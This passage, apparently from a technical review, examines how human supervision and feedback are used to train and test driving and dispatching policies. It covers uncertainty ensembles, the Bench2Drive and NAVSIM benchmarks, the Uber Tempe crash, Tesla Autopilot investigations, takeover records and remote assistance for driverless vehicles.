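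Mussi and colleagues belong to AI4REALNET, a European project developing these ideas. The project's official progress report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. It also describes procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload, but gives no results from trials with operators. The measures are a useful start, particularly if researchers use the same ones with controllers and dispatchers.

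Schneider (2026) used Flatland to test an alternative to reinforcement learning, a dispatch method that does not learn and always gives the same answer in the same situation. Dispatchers can inspect the reasons for its decisions and adjust its settings within fixed limits. A dispatcher who has to justify a cancelled train may well prefer this method to a somewhat better policy whose reasons are obscure. The German infrastructure manager DB InfraGO is already introducing an AI assistant for dispatchers, according to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*. If the assistant records which suggestions dispatchers reject and why, it could supply the sort of feedback that Flatland lacks.

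### Pilots and standard procedures

Unlike controllers and dispatchers, pilots are usually aboard the vehicle they supervise. In the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the US military research agency DARPA, learned policies flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, with safety pilots on board who could take over. Such flights can show whether a policy stays within safety limits in a real aircraft, but they are harder to interpret as evidence of trust. A test pilot may leave a policy in control because they trust it, or because they know exactly when they could still recover the aircraft.

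There is also less reason to adapt a policy to each pilot. Westin suggests that standard behaviour may suit the flight deck better than personal styles. Two pilots who may never have flown together need to know what the automation will do and what the other pilot expects of it. A policy trained on one captain's preferences could surprise the first officer. It would make more sense to collect feedback from many pilots and train the policy on the solutions they agree on.

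### What could carry over to cars

The professional studies involve few people, but their tasks differ more than their sample sizes.

| Study or task | People | Experience | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon controllers | 16 | 2.5 years on average | Up to 15 seconds |
| Swedish follow-up | 14 | 5 experienced controllers, 9 trainees | About 10 to 13 seconds in the trainee group |
| Italian and Swedish controllers | 32 analysed | 21 and 17 years on average | No fixed limit reported |
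| Learned policies in Flatland | None | None | Minutes for a dispatcher in a real emergency |

A driver may have only two or three seconds, so neither the acceptance rates nor the response times should carry over directly to driving. The Shannon simulator also ran at four times normal speed, so 15 seconds at the screen represented a minute of flight. Staff who advise driverless cars remotely are a closer match for controllers, since they also respond to requests from vehicles they are not in.

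Mussi and colleagues point out that railway signalling works independently of rescheduling, so a bad rescheduling decision cannot create a safety-critical situation. It can still strand thousands of passengers. Letting a policy learn from professionals in service is therefore safer in dispatching than in driving, where a steering policy can directly cause a crash.

The finding most likely to apply to cars is that people disagree with their own earlier choices. Researchers could easily check this by recording how drivers handle a merge or a parked van in a simulator, then showing them the same manoeuvre weeks later in a mirrored scene, as if a policy had chosen it. The rate at which drivers took over from their own replayed driving would show how many takeovers reflect changing preferences instead of faults. Researchers should also alter some replays slightly so that they lead to a collision.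 If drivers failed to intervene in these more often when the rest of the manoeuvre was in their own style, training cars to imitate their owners would make the cars less safe to supervise.

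## Tests under conditions absent from training

A policy trained with human help can face four kinds of distribution shift. The roads or weather may be new, other road users may behave in new ways, engineers may change the vehicle or its sensors, and the human supervisor may leave. The usual tests cover only some of these shifts.

| What changes | Example | Coverage in the usual tests |
|---|---|---|
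| Roads or weather | The car's first roundabout | New places are common, new kinds of road are rare |
| Behaviour of others | Pedestrians walking in the traffic lane | Poor, because simulator tests tend to repeat situations from training |
| Vehicle or sensors | A longer vehicle, or a camera mounted higher | Hardly ever on purpose |
| Supervisor | Nobody steers the car back from the kerb | Closed-loop tests run the policy alone, but most policies in them never had a supervisor |

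Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out in *Fail2Drive* that policies in CARLA benchmarks are usually tested on the same scenarios they were trained on, so a high score may reflect memorization. Li and colleagues at least tested HACO in a second CARLA town, on streets where the policy had never driven.

### An ensemble that asks for help

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested driving policies on kinds of road absent from training, where one of the policies could query an expert. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), trains several networks on random resamples of the same expert driving. Each network scores a possible path by the logarithm of how likely the expert would be to drive it. The networks give similar scores on familiar roads, but their scores can differ at a first roundabout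 because the training data contain no roundabouts.

Suppose three networks score two paths at such a roundabout (the numbers are invented):

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5.0 | −12 |
| Around the island | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | −5 |

A car with only network 1 would drive over the island. One version of RIP chooses the path with the highest average score, and a more pessimistic version chooses the path whose lowest score is highest. In this example, both choose a path around the island. The full method also favours paths that end near the destination.

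The warning signal is the variance of the scores for the chosen path y:

u(y) = Var[log q₁(y), log q₂(y), …],

where q₁(y) is the likelihood that network 1 gives the path. The variance is 24.7 for driving over the island and 0.2 for going around it. Since the car chose to go around, it would not raise an alarm. It would do so only if the networks disagreed even about the best path they could find.

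In the adaptive version, AdaRIP, the car requests a path from the expert whenever u(y) exceeds a threshold. It drives that path, adds it to its data and updates the networks online. The designers set the threshold to allow a chosen rate of missed dangers, so the number of unnecessary requests depends on how accurately u(y) detects danger.

Filos and colleagues trained the policies in one CARLA town and tested them on CARNOVEL, a set of scenes with features missing from that town.

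| CARNOVEL scenes | Routes × attempts | Single network | RIP, average score | RIP, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 7 × 10 | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 4 × 10 | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Busy town | 11 × 10 | 47% | 65% | 63% |
| Roundabouts | 5 × 10 | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Both versions of RIP beat the single network in every category. A policy that received exact information from the simulator completed 65.5 percent of the busy-town trips, compared with 64.5 percent for RIP, so the paper's claim that RIP beat every rival is not quite true. RIP also failed at most roundabouts. Its pessimism helps only if at least one of its networks gives a bad path a low score.

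The team tested the warning signal by collecting 50 crashes for each method and checking the signal four seconds before each crash, an interval based on studies of drivers' reaction times. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's score was not. AdaRIP's success on the hardest scenes rose as the expert answered more requests, although the paper shows this only in a chart.

The expert was CARLA's autopilot, a simulated supervisor that responds immediately. Filos and colleagues suggest that AdaRIP could work on real roads by prompting a human driver to take over, but the experiment doesn't show that a person could do so in time. They also leave open how to keep the networks from forgetting what they learned earlier during online updates.

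### What disagreement misses

Later work supports using disagreement as one warning sign among several. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a policy that generates many plans for the same scene. In one case, the plans differed more in speed shortly before a collision. The policy failed to anticipate other dangerous situations, possibly because its training had covered them one-sidedly.

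Disagreement within an ensemble can also rise because of randomness in the world rather than a lack of knowledge, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that the ensemble's variance mixes the two. For example, a pedestrian at a familiar crossing may or may not step out, and more training won't make that certain in advance. A car that requested help whenever its variance was high might therefore keep requesting it at the same crossing, however often people answered.

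The opposite error is more dangerous. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses an ensemble to predict what the car will observe next, and notes that its members may agree when the visible scene is simple, even if a van is hiding another vehicle. According to *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), ensembles also need a lot of computing power because every member performs its own full computation.

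The 2025 review *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* describes a comparison of several detectors, including one based on disagreement among five networks. The researchers who made the comparison suspect that their best detector did well because it captured the predictor's failures directly instead of inferring them from uncertainty. If someone removes the casual and precautionary takeovers, the rest could supply examples of such failures.

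### Short routes in a simulator

Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark used to test DriveDPO and TakeAD, has 220 routes of about 150 metres each, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026). The routes cover 44 types of difficult situation, such as merging or an unprotected turn. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the official training set also covers 44 such types. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that the policies see the test environments during training.

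*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the penalties in Bench2Drive's driving score. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it without an offence.

Yang and colleagues' July 2026 survey covers only policies with post-training, meaning they were refined after learning to imitate drivers. It lists TakeVLA as the best of these on this benchmark, with a score of 89.7 and success on 73.7 percent of routes. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, scored 92.4 in the comparison by Gerstenecker and colleagues.

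A car could beat TakeVLA on both measures and still be dangerous. If it finished every route but hit a pedestrian on one route in ten, it would have a driving score of 95 and a success rate of 90 percent, despite hitting 22 pedestrians in 33 kilometres.

Part of a policy's Bench2Drive score may come from the benchmark's default controller. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that this controller often replaces the policy's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. When they switched this off for two well-known policies on a ten-route subset, VAD's driving score stayed at about 52, while UniAD's fell from 53.4 to 19.8. A car that ignored its sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant 18 km/h scored 48.6. Ten routes are too few to distinguish scores between 48.6 and 53.4, but UniAD's fall is probably too large to be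 chance.

The same study found that the policies' input accidentally differed between training and testing. In training, the route point was usually about five metres ahead, but in testing it was roughly ten times as far away and moved in jumps. Making the test input resemble the training input raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. A developer who changed a camera or a navigation system could cause a similar loss without noticing.

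Settings outside the learned model also affect test results. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the success rate of one trained model varied between 40 and 49 percent depending only on how the controller picked a speed. Across eight models, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between Bench2Drive's comfort score and time spent standing still, so a car that gets stuck scores well on comfort.

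### Plans from real recordings

NAVSIM's standard test set has 12,146 recorded scenes, according to *SV-WAM* (2026). *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the policy sees each scene once and produces a four-second plan, which a simulated car follows while the traffic repeats its recorded movements.

The policy EvaDrive has the highest score in the survey by Yang and colleagues, 94.9, marginally above the recorded human drivers' 94.8. However, it completed only 40 percent of the Bench2Drive routes. It evidently plans well for four seconds when it starts from a position a human driver reached, which is much easier than dealing with its own mistakes.

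*FPD-Drive* (2026) notes that NAVSIM counts only collisions for which the tested car is responsible. A car that stopped abruptly for no reason might therefore keep its full collision score when the replayed car behind hit it, although it would lose points for progress.

NAVSIM's second version adds rules on driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping. It doesn't penalise a policy for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in that scene. This makes sense when the driver crossed a line to pass a parked van, but it also means a policy can copy a driver's bad habit without penalty.

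The second version's hard test set, navhard, has 450 scenes and comes closer to a closed loop. After the first four-second plan, the policy plans again from several prepared positions near the place where that plan ended. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the weight of each position as proportional to

exp(−d² / 0.2),

where d is its distance in metres from the end of the first plan. With two prepared positions, at 0.2 and 0.6 metres, the weights are 0.83 and 0.17. The program then multiplies the first score by the weighted average of the follow-up scores.

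EponaV2 has the best navhard score in the survey, 52.0. A policy that scored 72 in both stages of every scene would also get about 52, so the score doesn't mean that EponaV2 fails in half the scenes. A good result wouldn't rule out slow drift either, because each branch of the test ends after two short plans.

### Rare scenes and human ratings

Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, *WOD-E2E* (2025), contains 4,021 recorded segments of rare driving situations. Human raters rated several possible paths in each test scene, and a policy scores well if its path stays close to one they rated highly. Like the human comparisons behind DriveCritic, these ratings can reflect factors that NAVSIM's formula does not include, such as how much room the car leaves a cyclist.

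A policy called Poutine has the highest rating in the survey's table, 7.99 out of 10. But the test is open-loop, so a policy whose plans always end 20 centimetres too far to the right might score close to the maximum, even though a car that kept following them could reach the kerb within a minute.

### When tests rank policies differently

Open-loop distance from a recorded path poorly predicts closed-loop driving performance. Wang and colleagues compared seven policies and found no significant relation between the two. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score.

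NAVSIM did better, with a rank correlation with Bench2Drive of 0.90 across eight policies, where 1 means that both tests put the policies in the same order. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives both scores for three more policies, AutoVLA, DriveDPO and EvaDrive, and adding them lowers the correlation to 0.63. This figure is rough because the scores may come from differently trained versions of each policy, but the 0.90 evidently depended a lot on which policies were included.

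Wang and colleagues attribute the largest discrepancy, for a policy called SafeDrive, to excessive caution, which they say Bench2Drive penalizes as slow driving. Their own data make this doubtful, because SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than two policies that outperformed it in Bench2Drive. According to the paper, the scoring protocol used for this comparison also excludes slow driving from the driving score.

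NAVSIM is also becoming less useful for telling policies apart. In the survey's table, 11 policies built on large pretrained models score between 90.0 and 91.7. Yang and colleagues call this benchmark saturation and recommend harder test sets such as navhard. They also list coarse closed-loop metrics among the field's problems. A single average can hide serious failures, such as those of the imaginary car that hits 22 pedestrians.

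Real-vehicle tests could expose weaknesses that don't appear in simulation, but Yang and colleagues found few such tests in their survey. These tests use different vehicles, sensors, situations and measures, so nobody can use the results to rank the policies. Many papers also omit how long the policy takes to compute a plan, although a developer can measure this without a vehicle. One policy in the survey takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

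### Changing one thing at a time

A policy may score lower on new roads because they are unfamiliar or because they are harder. Fail2Drive separates these causes with 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned policies and found that success rates were on average 22.8 percent lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones. SimLingo's success rate, for example, fell from 79 to 55 percent.

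For the four strongest policies, a score combining driving and success fell by 7 percent when the right response was still to slow down or stop for something ahead. It fell by 34 percent when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout, and by 54 percent when it needed a new behaviour, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

Some failures show how narrow the policies' knowledge was. PlanT 2.0's score at one kind of building site fell from perfect to zero when the team removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. SimLingo collided in 87 percent of the cases where people were walking in its lane. All four policies drove into a wall that blocked the road and usually had a picture of a road on it. The picture cannot explain PlanT 2.0's failure, because that policy receives object positions instead of images.

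None of the seven policies had learned from human takeovers. A supervisor's corrections might also teach a car to respond to the cones, if every correction happened at a site that had them. Fail2Drive would be a good way to test this. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to CARLA, but a policy that hits a wall in a simulator is not ready for road testing.

### Making rare events common

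Fail2Drive can show that a policy fails in an unusual situation, but not how often such failures would happen in traffic. Shuo Feng, Haowei Sun and colleagues estimated crash rates in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by training the surrounding traffic to behave dangerously at critical moments, then correcting the result for how rare that behaviour is.

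The correction is *importance sampling*. If a manoeuvre has probability p in ordinary traffic and q in the test, each crash that follows it counts as

p / q

of a crash. Suppose a lorry cuts in dangerously in 1 of 100,000 encounters and the policy crashes in 20 percent of those cases. The true rate is 2 crashes per million encounters. In the test, the lorry cuts in half the time, so the policy crashes in 10 percent of encounters. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 1 in 50,000, and the estimate is again 2 per million.

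A thousand such encounters would produce about 100 crashes. Ordinary traffic would need about 50 million encounters to produce as many.

In a longer encounter, the weights of the individual moments multiply. If the test changed the traffic at every step, a few encounters could get enormous weights and dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore cut the training data down to the moments that affect safety. They report that their tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary ones. They also tried the method with a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

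The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model of ordinary traffic. If lorries cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated crash rate from this cause will be ten times too low. If the model omits crocodiles, which appear in Fail2Drive, the test will never include one, and weighting cannot correct for that. Accelerated testing is therefore best suited to rare combinations of familiar behaviour. Crash rates per mile on public roads do include unforeseen events, but the data accumulate slowly.

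### How many scenes are enough

Most of the human-guided policies in this field have faced far smaller tests. Take a policy that succeeds in 83 percent of 50 unseen scenes, and treat each scene as one independent trial. The standard error is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 50) = 0.053,

and about twice that, roughly 10 percentage points either way, is the usual 95 percent margin. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 93 percent. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,350 scenes. Even with Bench2Drive's 220 routes, TakeVLA's margin is about 6 points.

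Repeating the same scenes helps less than it seems. One older policy in CARNOVEL completed exactly 20 percent of its roundabout trips with no variation between repetitions. It probably succeeded on one of the five routes every time and failed on the other four, so its 50 trips contained little more information than five.

### A test for human-guided training

Testing a policy in more scenes would not show whether its training method works with different people. HACO's success rate ranged from 83 percent to zero across studies, and a benchmark score for one trained policy would not have revealed that variation. In a better test, developers would tune their method with one group of supervisors, and a new group would then train policies from scratch. Each policy would drive without human help in scenes that neither the developers nor the supervisors had seen.

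The number of supervisors limits how precisely the average success rate can be estimated. Suppose success rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between policies trained by different people. Even with unlimited scenes, the margin of error on the average is about 12 points with five supervisors and about 5 points with twenty.

A system that can ask for help also needs to be tested on when it asks. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) draw a useful distinction between states from which a policy would stay safe on its own and states from which it would eventually crash but a different response could still restore safety. Their method estimates both sets of states and corrects the policy only in the second. In 1,708 simulated scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, it cut safety incidents by 48 percent. Their safety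 guarantee requires knowing these sets exactly, but the working system estimates them with neural networks.

The same distinction could define a useful request for help. A tester would copy a moment from the simulator, let the policy continue alone in one copy, and let a person take over after a realistic delay in the other. If the policy crashes and the person doesn't, the system should have asked for help at that moment, and if both crash, it should have asked earlier.

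Suppose a system needed help at 50 of 1,000 such moments. If it asked for help at 40 of those and at 95 of the other 950, it would flag 80 percent of the dangerous moments, but only about 30 percent of its requests would be necessary. Supervisors might well start to ignore the requests, so the test should also record how quickly they respond late in a session.

Fail2Drive's paired routes would suit this test because they show whether the system requests supervisors' input more often when something unfamiliar appears in an otherwise identical scene. The benchmark's rules forbid training on its scenarios, so the supervisors' answers could not be used to update the policy before the final score.

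## Records of human supervision on public roads

Supervisors of automated vehicles on public roads either sit at the wheel or work remotely. Drivers have to notice trouble unprompted, while remote staff usually respond to help requests sent by the vehicle. Crash investigations, takeover logs and company statements record some of what they do. These records involve real danger, unlike simulator experiments, but they contain almost nothing about supervisors who watch carefully and never have to act.

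### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last seconds before the crash in detail.

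| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The system plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
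| 1.2 | 43 mph | It finds a bicycle in its path and begins a one-second pause |
| About 1 | 43 mph | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The system starts to slow gently and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator turns the wheel |

The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian or detected that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as stationary or, after a moment, as travelling along the next lane.

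Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to deal with the emergency during the pause, but the system did not alert her. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gently and sounded the alert, which in this case came 0.2 seconds before impact.

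The pause probably mattered less than the earlier failure to recognise a person. Uber also limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have been able to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand. At the braking rate local police estimated for that road, it would have stopped in about 22 metres. A driver who could see the woman by then would have had roughly two and a half seconds to react and still stop in time. Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television show.

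The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars. It had a camera pointed at the remaining operator but rarely reviewed the footage. It had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while the experimental system was driving. The NTSB describes long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse. After the crash, Uber put the second operator back, monitored operators' attention in real time and changed the software so that it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object.

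The log of those 19 minutes would have contained no takeover until the last 0.02 seconds. A training method that treats steps without a takeover as approved would have counted nearly all of that time as acceptable driving, including the five seconds in which the system failed to recognise a pedestrian.

### Drivers who own the car

Unlike the Tempe operator, owners of cars with partial automation are not paid to watch the road, and nobody reviews how well they do it unless they crash. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent almost three years investigating Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, and had reviewed 956 reported crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024. It had enough data on 109 crashes into something ahead to judge how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen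 the hazard at least five seconds before the crash. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it.

All 956 cases are crashes, so they can't show how often drivers fail to pay attention. A driver who looked up with two seconds to spare and braked in time would not be among them. The cases do show that many of the drivers had enough time to act, so faster reactions to sudden emergencies would not have been the main remedy.

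In December 2023, before the investigation ended, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. NHTSA began reviewing this remedy in April 2024, partly because updated cars had continued to crash.

The regulator has also investigated Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires the driver's constant supervision. It opened one case in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog, including one that killed a pedestrian. It opened another in October 2025 after reports of cars running red lights or entering the wrong lane. Both kinds of failure are hard to supervise, because a driver who sees fog can't tell how much of the road it hides from the cameras, and a driver gets very little warning when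 a car stopped at a red light starts moving.

Field studies provide the missing comparison with uneventful driving. In a 2021 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, 20 people each drove one of two cars for about a month. Those whose car could centre itself in the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start. The sample is small, but most of the trust experiments described earlier lasted one or two sessions, which is too short to detect a change over weeks.

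In a later study by the same institute, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. Over the month, they let fewer reminders escalate into stronger warnings, so they had clearly learned to answer them. This doesn't show that they were watching the road, since a tug on the wheel was enough to answer a reminder.

### What ordinary takeovers look like

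Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected records of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation. Each record runs from ten seconds before the system switched off to ten seconds after, and includes video of the road ahead, the car's motion and the driver's use of the controls. About two thirds of the records come from carmakers' own systems and the rest from openpilot, software that owners can add to a car.

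The clips support the earlier warning against treating every disengagement as a fault:

| Situation | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a light or sign | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Staying in lane or following a vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Unclear or unusual | 254 | 2% |

Three fifths of the takeovers happened because the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. Separating these from the other takeovers takes a lot of work. Reviewers who relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels only 79 percent of the time. Training data labelled this way is therefore likely to contain a fair number of errors, even after people have watched the video.

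Wang and Zhou based most of their analysis on 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle. When the driver braked or steered, the action began before the system switched off in 65.6 percent of cases. The median lead was 0.08 seconds. That is less than one step at ten decisions a second, so the logged time of a disengagement should be accurate enough for most training purposes.

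The danger often continued to grow after the takeover. Wang and Zhou measured it with *time to collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

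This doesn't mean that the drivers reacted badly. If a car is closing in when the driver takes over, the time to collision is usually already falling, and it keeps falling until the brakes have had some effect. In the example above, it starts to rise only once the car slows by more than 1.25 metres per second squared relative to the vehicle ahead:

(closing speed)² / gap = 5² / 20 = 1.25.

For a learning algorithm, the delay matters more than the 0.08 seconds, because scoring a driver's correction by what happens in the following second would often make it look harmful.

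### Why drivers step in

Wang and Zhou also asked whether drivers take over when the car brakes later than people would. They fitted a formula to 822 cases in which the driver continued to follow the same vehicle after taking over. Leaving out a delay of about a third of a second, the fitted braking is

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × (closing speed / s),

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and s the gap in metres. The last factor is *looming*, the inverse of time to collision. At 25 metres a second, with a gap of 30 metres that closes at 5 metres a second, the formula gives about 2.7 metres per second squared, which is firm but not emergency braking. If the gap is 60 metres, it gives 1.2.

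The program used this formula to simulate one second of human driving from the same starting point and compared the result with what the automated car had done. If the looming was greater than in the simulation, the car had braked later than people typically would. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20 percent higher.

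The main analysis covered 1,887 approaches to another vehicle, of which 308 ended in a disengagement within three seconds. These 308 were selected for the model and are not a count of all takeovers. Of them, 209 began with braking, 15 with the accelerator and 18 with steering alone. In another 54 the driver had touched the controls earlier but not at the disengagement, and in 12 no input was recorded. Drivers can also switch the system off with a button, and it can switch itself off, so a log of pedals and steering does not always show whether the driver or the system ended the automated driving.

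Late braking does little to help predict these takeovers, although it is a plausible reason for many of them. Adding the comparison with human braking raised the score on Wang and Zhou's measure from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. An engineer could still use the comparison to sort fleet records, because a takeover that follows unusually late braking is more likely to contain a useful correction than one on an open road.

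Some takeovers, however, may stem from the detection errors mentioned earlier, which retraining the policy would not fix. In a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, 323 involved a rapid approach to a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded data. Wang and Zhou could not determine which component caused these errors.

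The collection has limitations that more clips would not fix. Some drivers contributed far more than others, and people who install recording software in their cars may be unusually interested in automation. The cameras faced the road, so the clips don't show where drivers were looking. Like other takeover records, the clips also leave out most hazards that drivers missed.

### Advice from a distance

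Driverless vehicles still need human help. In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and the other six described broadly similar arrangements. When a vehicle meets a situation it may not be able to handle alone, such as an odd road closure, it sends a request. A person looks at the camera images and answers a question, approves the vehicle's plan or suggests another path. The vehicle then decides whether it can follow the advice safely.

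The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) adds figures for network delay that some companies supplied later.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle? | Location of staff | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
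| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

The senator's staff treat network delay as a serious danger and cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of it could make remote driving unsafe. That concern applies mainly to Tesla. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which matters to someone steering it around a parked car. When a remote worker only gives advice, the network delay is small compared with the time the worker needs to look at the scene and answer. Waymo says this takes seconds, and the vehicle has to operate without help during that time anyway.

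Tesla says its staff take direct control only as a last resort, to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. According to one passage in its letter, they can take over at 2 mph or less, but according to another, the car must be stationary. Waymo's tool would let specially trained staff move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, for example onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training.

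All seven companies maintain that their vehicles can reject bad advice, but in at least one case a vehicle didn't. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The senator's staff ask whether network delay or the assistant's lack of an American driving licence played a part, but they have no evidence for either. A simpler possible explanation is that the car asked about the bus because it was unsure, and so had no good grounds for rejecting the answer. A vehicle can check whether a suggested path is clear of obstacles much more easily than whether a remote assistant has read the scene correctly.

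Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote staff had played a part. Only Motional answered directly, saying there had been none. Waymo called the information confidential, Zoox pointed to crash reports filed with the regulator, May Mobility did both, and Tesla did not address the question. The letters are therefore a poor basis for judging whether Tesla's remote driving is safe.

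### Remote answers as training data

Remote staff also produce feedback that a policy could learn from. Motional says that plans reviewed by its staff can become training data, to reduce how often vehicles need help. When a staff member supplies an alternative path, the record can serve as a preference label that ranks the person's plan above the vehicle's. An approval is similar to a step where nobody intervened, but it is stronger evidence because somebody was certainly looking at that moment.

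Staff can still approve plans carelessly. Motional assesses its staff partly on how quickly they resolve a request, and Waymo on correctness and handling time. Approving the vehicle's plan is presumably faster than drawing a new one, so staff under pressure or who trust the system may approve too many plans. An auditor could check this by occasionally sending staff recorded scenes with a plan known to be bad. Waymo already trains its staff on replays of real events, so it could add this check fairly easily.

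Working conditions probably affect the quality of the labels too. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's staff work shifts of less than eight hours, with a ten-minute rest after every 75 minutes. The results of the short simulator sessions described earlier don't extend to the eleventh hour of a night shift.

In one sign of progress, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent in 2026. The company credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. But these are shares of an undisclosed total. If there had been 1,000 interactions a week in 2022, about 900 would have concerned obstacles and 100 other issues. If the other interactions had stayed at 100, those about obstacles would have fallen to about 6 by 2026. If the others had risen to 1,000, those about obstacles would still have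 fallen to about 64, but the total would have grown slightly.

### How many people a fleet needs

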